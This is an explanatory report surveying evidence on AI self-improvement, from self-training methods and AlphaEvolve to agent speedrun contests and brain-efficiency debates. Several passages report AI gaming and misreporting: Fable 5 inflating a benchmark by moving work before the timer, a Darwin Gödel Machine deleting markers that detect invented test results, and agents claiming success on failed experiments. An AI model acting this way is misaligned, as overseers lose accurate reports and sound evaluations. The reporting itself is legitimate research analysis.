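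Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Algorithms that learn more from each example would reduce that need, and Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho's 2024 paper found most past algorithmic progress to be of this kind. But companies still spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts, which they would have little reason to do if their models could already produce equally good data.

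## What have automated improvement methods achieved so far?

Researchers have now used AI for nearly every kind of work that goes into making a model, from writing training data to choosing experiments. Few forecast the size of the gain beforehand. Most worked with small models, where a trial takes minutes and a program can calculate the score. Their results are still the most direct evidence about self-improvement, especially when they repeated a method for several rounds or used it on a frontier model.

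### Training on a model's own outputs

STaR, an early success, trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and tested it on common-sense questions with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J answered 36.6% correctly when its prompt included a few worked examples. Ordinary training on the correct answers raised its score to 60.0%, while STaR raised it to 72.5%, nearly matching a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large. Because the model can't learn this way from problems it never solves, the team showed it the correct answers to those problems and asked for reasoning that would lead to them.

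*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from about the same time, contains one of the few advance predictions about such methods. Written without knowledge of any work on the gain from each further round, it guesses with 65% confidence that returns will generally diminish.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to the ones it wrote in the previous round. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 58.1 to 60.8 in the first round, to 62.1 in the second and to 63.2 after the fourth. The gain per round fell from 2.7 points to 1.3, and then to an average of about 0.5 over the last two rounds. SPIN trains on the difference between the model's answers and the human ones, so the gains were bound to level off as that difference shrank.

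In self-rewarding training, a model learns from its own judgments of its answers, without human answers to copy. Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a 70-billion-parameter model write several answers to each request, score them and learn to prefer the ones it scored highest. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% in one round and to 20.4% in the next, so the second gain was nearly as large as the first. But two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers.

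A model that grades its own answers can also learn to repeat its mistakes. R-Zero, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, trains one copy of a model to write hard problems and another to solve them. The solver answers each problem many times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. Over three rounds, the problems got harder and the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. Absolute Zero avoids this by running code to check its answers, so it only works on tasks that code can check.

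Quality can collapse when language models are trained on unchecked model output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output until the text became repetitive nonsense. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any passage, a sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting it, in which case a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stops if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. This prevents damage, but improving the model requires some way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

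Frontier developers use the version with checked answers as part of reinforcement learning, so the general idea works in the largest models. But nobody could have calculated from GPT-J's 12.5-point gain how much the method would improve o3.

### Searching for better code

The best evidence of a gain at full scale comes from AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs every new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

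Since Gemini was helping to train Gemini, this was a small but complete feedback loop. Google said the change cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time. Ten such discoveries, each in a different part of the code, would save about 10%.

TTT-Discover, a 2026 system, keeps training its model while it searches for a solution. It rewrote a kernel from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and its version ran more than 15% faster than the best human one. The engineers who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but "executed better".

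The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), has a coding agent rewrite its own harness. The system tests each new agent and adds it to an archive, then picks agents from the archive to make the next changes. The first agent solved 20% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On a second coding test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

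This is closer to strict RSI than AlphaEvolve is, because the agent that makes the changes also changes. The system improved less when the team kept that agent fixed, which is direct evidence that a better improver helped. But the language model stayed the same throughout. Most of what the agent added, such as better file-editing tools and several attempts at each problem, makes better use of abilities the model already had. Zhang and colleagues did not try to improve a training run.

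### What agents add to a small training run

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent experiment on a GPT-2-sized model for two days. Each trial took about five minutes on a single chip. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by 11%. Karpathy had tuned the training program by hand and missed all 20 or so. They were mostly small adjustments, such as different constants for the optimiser, and he said the work was not yet novel research.

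The public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly allows a comparison between AI agents and people. By spring 2026, contributors had cut the training time to 1.4 minutes through 77 successive improvements, four of which involved AI agents. Two of those four reduced the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, according to Cunningham and Shetty, whereas the human-invented Muon optimiser had reduced it by 21%. Another of the agents found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed.

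METR compared agents and people by cost in July 2026. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. It defined a model's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the model and a person would make equal progress. The model would make more progress than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

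The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. By comparison, $10,000 of human labour should have produced a gain of about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and called most of what the agents did "fiddling with knobs".

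The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The agents spent most of their money on chips for experiments, so a more economical harness would have made them cheaper, though METR doubted that it would have improved their best results much.

A month later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a far more impressive result. The company ran 18 models 153 times on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't help. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

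Opus 4.8 probably did so much better here than in METR's test because it started from a less refined program. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the human record and could still make many improvements that people had already found, while METR's began from a program that people and a few agents had spent nearly two years refining. Fable 5's progress also slowed, from 280 steps saved on its first day to only 284 more over the following week or so. These figures come from the best runs of a noisy test, in which two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

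Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas. The best ones ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests and returning to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and the company was not convinced that the discoveries would work in real training runs. The company also cites NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in 2.7 days, only about 2% of the time.

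In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result, mainly because of its performance in a low-budget version of the GPT-2 contest. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Scores in these contests can be misleading when agents find ways around the rules. In Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Fable 5 appeared to cut the time by 22%, but the real gain was 7.6%. It had moved some of the work to before the timer started and made the program wait 60 seconds before each timed run so the chip could cool. It also submitted the same program repeatedly to try to get a faster machine.

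The genuine gain came from training on shrunken images first. This trick is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in this one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also generated this idea but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 incorrectly judged that the existing programs already did something similar.

### Anthropic's recurring speed test

The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in Anthropic's test of small training programs is much larger than any of these gains, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent a speed-up of real training. An inefficient starting program can inflate such figures. In AlgoTune, a benchmark of mathematical programs, the agent achieved one of the largest gains, 142-fold, by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library that does the same calculations much faster.

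The comparison between models is more informative because they all start from the same program. It is strong evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work. Someone who saw the 3-fold result in 2025 could have predicted further improvement, but they couldn't have predicted the 52-fold result from knowledge of deep learning. Anthropic has not published a corresponding gain for its large training runs.

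How much faster people work with a better model matters more to a company. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This isn't directly comparable with the 3-fold and 52-fold scores in Anthropic's test, which came from different models, but it is probably closer to how much a new model speeds up a researcher's daily work.

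### Choosing what to try next

An AI that runs experiments well may still choose bad ones. Anthropic tested models' choices using 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

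Anthropic chose these moments because the human decision was poor, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had decided well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's decision only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time on poor decisions and 20% on good ones, more than 68% of decisions would have to be poor for it to win more than half the time overall. A researcher who could recognise good advice might benefit from it even if far fewer decisions were poor.

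Agents have also run whole projects. In Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones, agents designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as the two human researchers probably did in their week, and used about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

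Without a score to aim at, agents have done much worse. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with almost no human help. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents fell back on familiar methods from their training data and lost track of earlier decisions during long tasks. They also drifted towards simpler methods when the planned one proved difficult, and sometimes claimed success when the experiment had obviously failed.

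These agents used models from 2025, which were much weaker than today's. But in the later experiment with questions from unpublished human papers, agents still drifted from their instructions and had trouble abandoning dead ends. Both failures waste experiment compute.

### Why single gains do not simply multiply

Someone might take the gains from all these methods and multiply them. A 10-fold gain in one part of training and a 5-fold gain in another would then make a 50-fold gain. This is wrong when the parts use compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary stages whose costs add up:

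1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole process, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two stages. If each stage uses half the compute and AI cuts the second stage's compute to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 50 + 5 = 55, so the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient.

| AI's gain in the second stage | Cost of the first stage | Cost of the second stage | Gain for the whole process |
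|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 50 | 25 | 1.33 |
| 10-fold | 50 | 5 | 1.82 |
| 100-fold | 50 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 | 2 |

The first doubling of the second stage's efficiency cuts the total cost by a quarter. Once that stage is 10 times as efficient, it accounts for only 9% of the remaining cost, and doubling its efficiency again saves less than 5%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the kind of code in Anthropic's test took up a tenth of a real training run, making it 52 times faster would make the whole run only 1.11 times faster.

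Cunningham and colleagues use this to explain why AI progress may come in temporary growth spurts. Suppose AI is good at improving only the second stage. Better models improve that stage, which makes training cheaper and leads to still better models, so progress speeds up for a while. But the second stage makes up less and less of the total cost, until even a large improvement to it hardly helps the next model. A forecaster who measured the feedback during the spurt would find it strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but would be wrong to assume it would last.

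A stage can also run out of possible improvements. For example, a kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Other kinds of efficiency have improved by orders of magnitude and have no known limit nearby. Two methods may remove the same waste, in which case the second adds little once the first is in place. Forecasting therefore requires knowing how much compute each stage uses, how far each is from its limit and how much the methods overlap. AI companies have published little about any of these for their largest runs.

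### The apple-picking model

The agents' early success and later slowdown fit a simple model by Cunningham and Shetty. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach all of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

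In an invented example, a tree has 100 apples, and an agent can reach the lowest 40. For each unit of money spent on it, the agent picks half of the low apples that remain. A person paid the same amount picks a tenth of all the apples that remain.

| Units spent | Agent alone | Person alone | Agent for two units, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
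| 4 | 37.5 | 34 | 43 |
| 5 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

The agent leads at first, but the person overtakes it between the fourth and fifth units. That point is the agent's expenditure horizon. Switching to the person after two units is best, because in the third unit the agent would pick only 5 apples and the person would pick 7. From then on the person picks a tenth of the remaining apples per unit, as before. The agent's two units put the work about 1.4 units ahead of where a person alone would be, and that lead doesn't grow after the switch.

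A second agent therefore adds much less than the first. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that running it again would not add another week's or month's worth of progress. Likewise, an agent will improve a program less if other agents have already improved it. This is one reason the two studies of the GPT-2 contest gave such different impressions.

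The model predicts a one-time jump in progress whenever a stronger agent can find harder improvements. In practice the jumps would probably be hard to tell apart, because companies release AI models often and each human discovery gives agents new things to improve. The model also leaves out people's use of AI to speed up their own work, and it assumes that earlier improvements don't affect how easy the next one is to find. Fable 5's pairs of changes, which helped only in combination, don't quite fit that assumption.

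After an agent has worked on a problem for a while, researchers can fit a curve to its progress and estimate where it will level off. They can't yet tell in advance how much further the next model will get, or how many improvements there are to find, and a forecast of recursive self-improvement would need both.

### The advantage of tasks that are easy to check

Nearly all the successes so far are on tasks where a computer can check the result cheaply. An agent can test hundreds of versions of a kernel in a day, because each test takes seconds and a faster kernel is clearly better. Finding out whether a new architecture works at full scale may take a training run that costs millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with making trained models cheaper to run and getting more out of them through better prompts and harnesses, and less with architectures.

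Automated discoveries are more likely to transfer to large training runs when they can be tested under the same conditions. AlphaEvolve's kernel transferred because Google could time it on the same chips and calculations that Gemini's training used. Success in a one-minute training run doesn't show that an optimiser will work in a large run. Program-designed architectures such as the Evolved Transformer had the same difficulty. A discovery from the small GPT-2 contest can still succeed at scale, as Muon did. Humans invented this optimiser, and it was later used to train very large open models such as Kimi K2. No optimiser invented by an AI agent has a comparable record yet.

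Even results that are easy to check need careful human review. Fulcrum had to time Fable 5's solution 200 times and remove the parts that exploited the rules. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers its designers used to detect invented test results. More complicated tasks have more of these loopholes, and Fulcrum argues that closing them all would be very difficult for a project as large as training a frontier model.

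### Could AI improve the remaining stages too?

The limits on single methods would matter much less if AI began to improve the stages it now leaves unchanged. In the two-stage example, a 10-fold gain in the second stage makes the process 1.8 times as efficient. A later 10-fold gain in the first stage makes it another 5.5 times as efficient, for 10-fold in total. The later gain has three times the effect on the whole process because it removes the bottleneck. A forecaster who had seen progress level off just below 2-fold would greatly underestimate it.

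In software engineering, AI has already created a bottleneck and then relieved part of it. When Claude started writing most of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A test on old code showed that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, though people still have to deal with the other two-thirds.

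Research judgement is a harder case, but Anthropic argues that models may acquire it in time, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in the test of research decisions supports this, though the test covers only single steps in one company's work. Even if models' judgement did not improve, each researcher could direct many more experiments than before, given enough compute. The apple-picking model represents self-improvement as an agent that grows taller as it picks apples. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that progress would sustain itself if each generation made a larger improvement to the next than it had received from the last, which depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach.

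The most relevant evidence comes from inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of research speed at Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If so, AI may already be helping with more stages of research than the public experiments cover. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check which stages AI is helping with.

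## How much could AI improve without new chips?

Automated methods have mostly gained a few per cent on programs that people had already refined. These results show how quickly today's agents find improvements, but not how many remain. People who expect large gains on existing hardware often cite the human brain, because brains did all AI research until recently and seem to have needed less computation than a frontier model.

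### The argument from the brain

The argument has four premises:

1. A person becomes an expert with about 10^24 operations of brain activity.
2. Companies train frontier models with far more operations than that, and the models still can't do everything an expert can.
3. A program running on ordinary AI chips could learn as well as the brain with about as many operations.
4. AI systems could find such a program, or a better one, before long.

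If all four are true, existing chips could train much more capable models than they do now.

The figure of 10^24 operations is the brain's speed multiplied by the length of a human education. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy study, described in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain at its tasks. An education of thirty years lasts about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 operations. Other estimates of the brain's speed differ by a factor of ten in each direction. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that 10^14 is a very conservative upper bound, while Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written extensively about the brain's efficiency, allows for as much as 10^16.

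| Brain operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Human educations in a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 1,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 10 |

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the gap in computation between a frontier model and a brain is probably between nothing and 1,000-fold. A frontier model also learns much more than one person does, including how to write code in dozens of languages and answer questions in law, medicine and chemistry. If 10^26 operations give a model the equivalent of 100 educations in different subjects, it learns about as efficiently as a person. The premise that models are wasteful is therefore much weaker than it looks from the raw numbers, though it still has some force for the skills that models lack.

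The premise about ordinary chips has a different problem, which is that these chips access memory much more slowly than they do arithmetic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell points out that a brain also moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes in and out of memory over 30 years. He guesses that GPT-4's training took about 10^25 arithmetic operations but only 10^22 memory operations, so by this measure it did less than a brain does. A high-end chip of 2023 could do about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each memory operation, so a program has to use each number it fetches many times for the chip to run at full speed. A synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, stores a number and computes with it in the same place. A faithful copy of the brain would therefore run slowly on existing chips, and the argument needs an algorithm that is as good as the brain's but suits different hardware.

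Nobody knows how much memory such an algorithm would need either. Cannell counts 2 × 10^14 synapses in the brain at about 5 bits each, or 10^15 bits, which would fill more than 1,000 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that a brain has learned at most about 10^11 bits of information, which is 10,000 times less and would fit on a gaming card.

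The brain compares even better with AI on energy use. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) note that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. But some of that advantage comes from the brain's hardware, which new software can't reproduce on existing chips.

### What a person learns from

People also seem to need much less data than language models. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that an older person has learned from about 10 billion words and that GPT-3 learned from 100 billion. His estimate for people is high because it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 3,000 times as many.

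Measured in bits instead of words, people take in more data than language models do. Cannell estimates that a person's eyes take in about five images a second, each worth 100,000 bits after compression, which comes to 10^15 bits over a lifetime, or 1,000 times as much as GPT-3's training text. He suggests that language models need so many words because they have to learn what words mean without seeing or touching anything. This probably explains part of the gap in word counts, but people born blind become experts too, so most of the visual data can't be necessary.

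Cannell also argues that AI has already matched human data efficiency in the board game Go. He says AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, reached champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But he bases this on 100,000 training updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At about 100 positions a game, AlphaZero would have trained on 4 million games, 100 times what a professional plays in ten years. Cannell himself later wrote that it trained on far more games than any human expert.

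Another objection is that a brain doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped it. By Forethought's estimate, the human genome can specify only about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of the brain's learning algorithm. That is too little to hold most of what an expert knows, but enough for a very good way of learning. Finding it may have taken an enormous evolutionary search. A common rough calculation multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per second each, which gives 10^41 operations, or 10^15 times as many as a training run of 10^26 operations.

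An AI would almost certainly need far fewer than evolution did. Evolution wasn't selecting for research ability, and it could only keep mutations that happened to help, whereas engineers can calculate which way to adjust each number in a network. Still, the brain is only evidence that a good learning algorithm exists, and we can infer very little from it about how long an AI would take to find one.

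### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is a poor design that AI will easily surpass. He has estimated that its computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and he expects its software to be less than 1% efficient too. Cannell's reply, in *Brain Efficiency*, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), amounts to this argument:

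1. The brain uses nearly as little energy as any conventional computer could for the same work.
2. Evolution also came close to the best way of learning.
3. An AI that matches the brain will therefore have used up most of the possible improvements.
4. So AI can't race far beyond human level in days or weeks.

The energy premise starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. A brain that does 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts uses about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. Cannell calculates that a synapse needs at least about 6,000 electronvolts to multiply with the necessary precision, because it represents numbers by the strength of a noisy signal. By that estimate, the brain uses about 100 times the minimum energy, and Cannell thinks the energy needed to send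 signals along its wiring accounts for much of that difference.

A critic writing as DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that physics doesn't require a computer to represent numbers with noisy signals. The critic put the minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers at about 0.32 electronvolts, which would leave the brain a factor of two million from the limit. The critic also argued that moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive full of data can drift through space forever without using any. Cannell replied that his limits apply to conventional computers, and accepted that he should have said so more consistently.

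Cannell and two others then paid for a contest to check the physics. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), one entrant calculated that an ordinary 100-metre cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's theory set a minimum of about 10. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and called its model of wires "likely invalid". The physicist David Wolpert had already said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that he expected signalling in neurons to be very far from theoretical limits.

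This dispute matters less for existing hardware, because new software can't change how much energy a transistor needs. How much AI could improve without new chips therefore depends on the premise about learning methods. Cannell admits that his case for that premise is "softer and less quantitative". He notes that large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, and that AI researchers also arrived at neural networks. He adds that game programmers needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new console, and that nobody will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

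Both points show that some designs are dead ends and some machines have firm limits, but not that today's training methods are near a limit. Contributors to the small GPT-2 contest found a 32-fold saving in about two years. They started from an unrefined recipe, but much of what a company does with a new kind of training is also unrefined. Cannell himself says he has found room for perhaps a few factors of ten of improvement, although he thinks AI will need much of that just to reach human level.

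### Why an efficient brain would leave room for rapid progress

If Cannell is right about everything up to human level, the brain is hard to beat per watt. But a data centre that uses 100 megawatts uses as much power as 10 million brains at 10 watts each.

Cannell wrote in *Brain Efficiency* that someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train about 1,000 human-like agents on about 1,000 chips in roughly a month, for $1 million. He also calculated that the chips Nvidia made in 2021 alone had the computing power of about 5 million brains, and Nvidia has made far more since. If software as good as the brain's existed, the chips already in use could run a population of researchers much larger than the whole field of AI. Every copy could start with the same training, because copying a trained network takes almost no time.

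Individual AIs might also become more able. A commenter on Cannell's post noted that Einstein achieved far more in physics than an average person with a brain of about the same size. Better software could presumably produce even larger differences. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates such differences, and that none of the about 100 billion people who have lived was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is a fair point about human brains, but evolution didn't select them for mathematical ability, so it is weak evidence about what software could do.

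Cannell's best argument for slower progress is that training takes time. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 6 × 10^26 operations a week. If human-level AI took 10^26 operations to train and each further level took ten times as many, an AI that seized every chip on Earth still couldn't reach the next level within a week. This makes an explosion in days very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one over months or years. The calculation also depends on each level needing more compute, while the argument from the brain is about getting more from the same compute. One commenter who broadly agreed with Cannell still expected software to bring about a 100-fold improvement in 6 to 12 months.

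### Sudden insights or a crowded search

Whether AI could soon find a much better method depends partly on how such methods arrive, which Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in September 2021, two months before their exchange about EfficientZero.

Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that our ancestors had acquired better algorithms, which made additional neurons worth having. If intelligence came mainly from more neurons, evolution should have produced it long before humans. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have fed big brains more easily than apes could, because the extra brain would have taken a smaller share of their food. An AI that found a comparable improvement to its algorithms could become far more capable on the chips it already had.

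Christiano thought that size explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and people. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate among primates and birds well before humans appeared, so he saw no reason to treat the growth that led to humans as special. General intelligence may also have been of little use to most animals. The question is unsettled, partly because the same fossils fit both explanations.

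Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about technology for similar reasons. Christiano expects large jumps mainly in neglected areas, and many people now work on AI. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a leap, but it needed years of further work before it mattered, and by then many people were improving aeroplanes. Yudkowsky replied that people who expect smooth progress can always find an industry that shows it. He thought that an AI might barely be able to improve itself until it crossed some threshold, and then improve very fast.

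Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year, then jumped ahead of that trend. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate but took about five. After allowing for better hardware and other distortions, Christiano put AlphaZero roughly ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before.

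Large language models receive a lot of attention, yet their progress still sometimes jumps. The move from GPT-4o to o3 brought more than three years' worth of progress in about one. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which had received less attention for language models than pretraining had. Christiano's rule seems to hold here, except that a heavily studied field can still contain neglected areas, and work on one of them can bring years of progress. The jumps from EfficientZero and o3 were each worth a few years of progress, well short of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

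Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to transform itself in two years would come before one that could do it in two hours. Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, thought the second would come years after the first.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reads the history of language models as evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. That would leave limited room for software improvements within the current approach. But he expects a different approach to replace language models eventually, and if researchers reach its limits just as quickly, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman very suddenly.

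### Can a neural network rewrite itself?

Around 2022, critics began to argue that Yudkowsky's original picture of RSI, in which an AI rapidly rewrites its own code, is implausible for deep learning. A modern model's abilities are stored in billions of numbers set by training, and no person or AI can read those numbers well enough to find the inefficient parts. Deeper improvements require training a new model, which can take months and a great deal of money.

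They were right about the trained numbers, but a model also has source code in another sense. People write the optimiser, the harness, the software that selects training data and the program that defines the network. The trained numbers are more like the machine instructions a compiler produces from a program. Few programmers edit those instructions by hand. Most change the program and compile it again. An AI can likewise change the training program and train a successor, as people do now, without understanding what any particular number in the network does.

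AI is already helping to improve AI on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, for example, improved Gemini's training. An AI can also rewrite its harness (the software around the model), which requires no training, or choose examples for further training of an existing model, which takes far less compute than training a new one.

The remaining part of the objection is about speed. An AI that rewrote its own code could go through many versions in a day, whereas one that has to train each successor may need weeks or months per version. The critics also doubted that the total gain would be large, because scaling laws show steeply diminishing returns to compute. Those diminishing returns suggest that each further gain in capability will need a larger gain in efficiency than the last, but they don't establish how much more efficient training could become.

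### An attempt to count the remaining improvements

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much AI could improve without new chips. They imagine an AI that can do all AI research and ask how much more efficient its training could become before software reached its limits.

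They start by comparing the computation used to train this AI with the computation a person uses to learn. They assume 10^28 operations for the AI and 10^24 for a person, a gap of 10^4. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of 10^2 to 10^6. Much of this gap comes from their assumption about the AI. If 10^26 operations were enough to train it, the central estimate would fall to 10^2.

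They then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Training for much longer than a human lifetime | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3- to 10-fold |
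| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

The low figures multiply to about 10^4 and the high figures to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought the high total was extreme and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10^10. Including the distance to human learning raises the range to 10^6 to 10^16. They treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year.

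The largest item in the table is the easiest to test. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, but 30 years last only about 10^9 seconds. If each synapse is a parameter and each second a token, the brain has far too little data for its size by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, the Chinchilla formula gives such a brain the same loss as a network with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, which needs about 50,000 times less compute. This is how the gain could reach nearly 100,000-fold.

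But real language models of that size are far less capable than a person. Either a second of experience is worth much more than a token, or brains follow a different scaling law. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's law might be completely different, which is why their range for this item is so wide. Removing the item would divide the low total by ten and the unadjusted high total by 100,000.

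The other six items have even less evidence behind them. For several, the paper says only that the size is hard to know, then gives a range. It says the whole estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and that the implied gains would be much larger than any researchers have documented. The final range covers a factor of ten billion. The estimate is still useful as a list of reasons why human learning might not be the limit, but its numbers are closer to two people's intuitions than to measurements.

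### Which limits are known?

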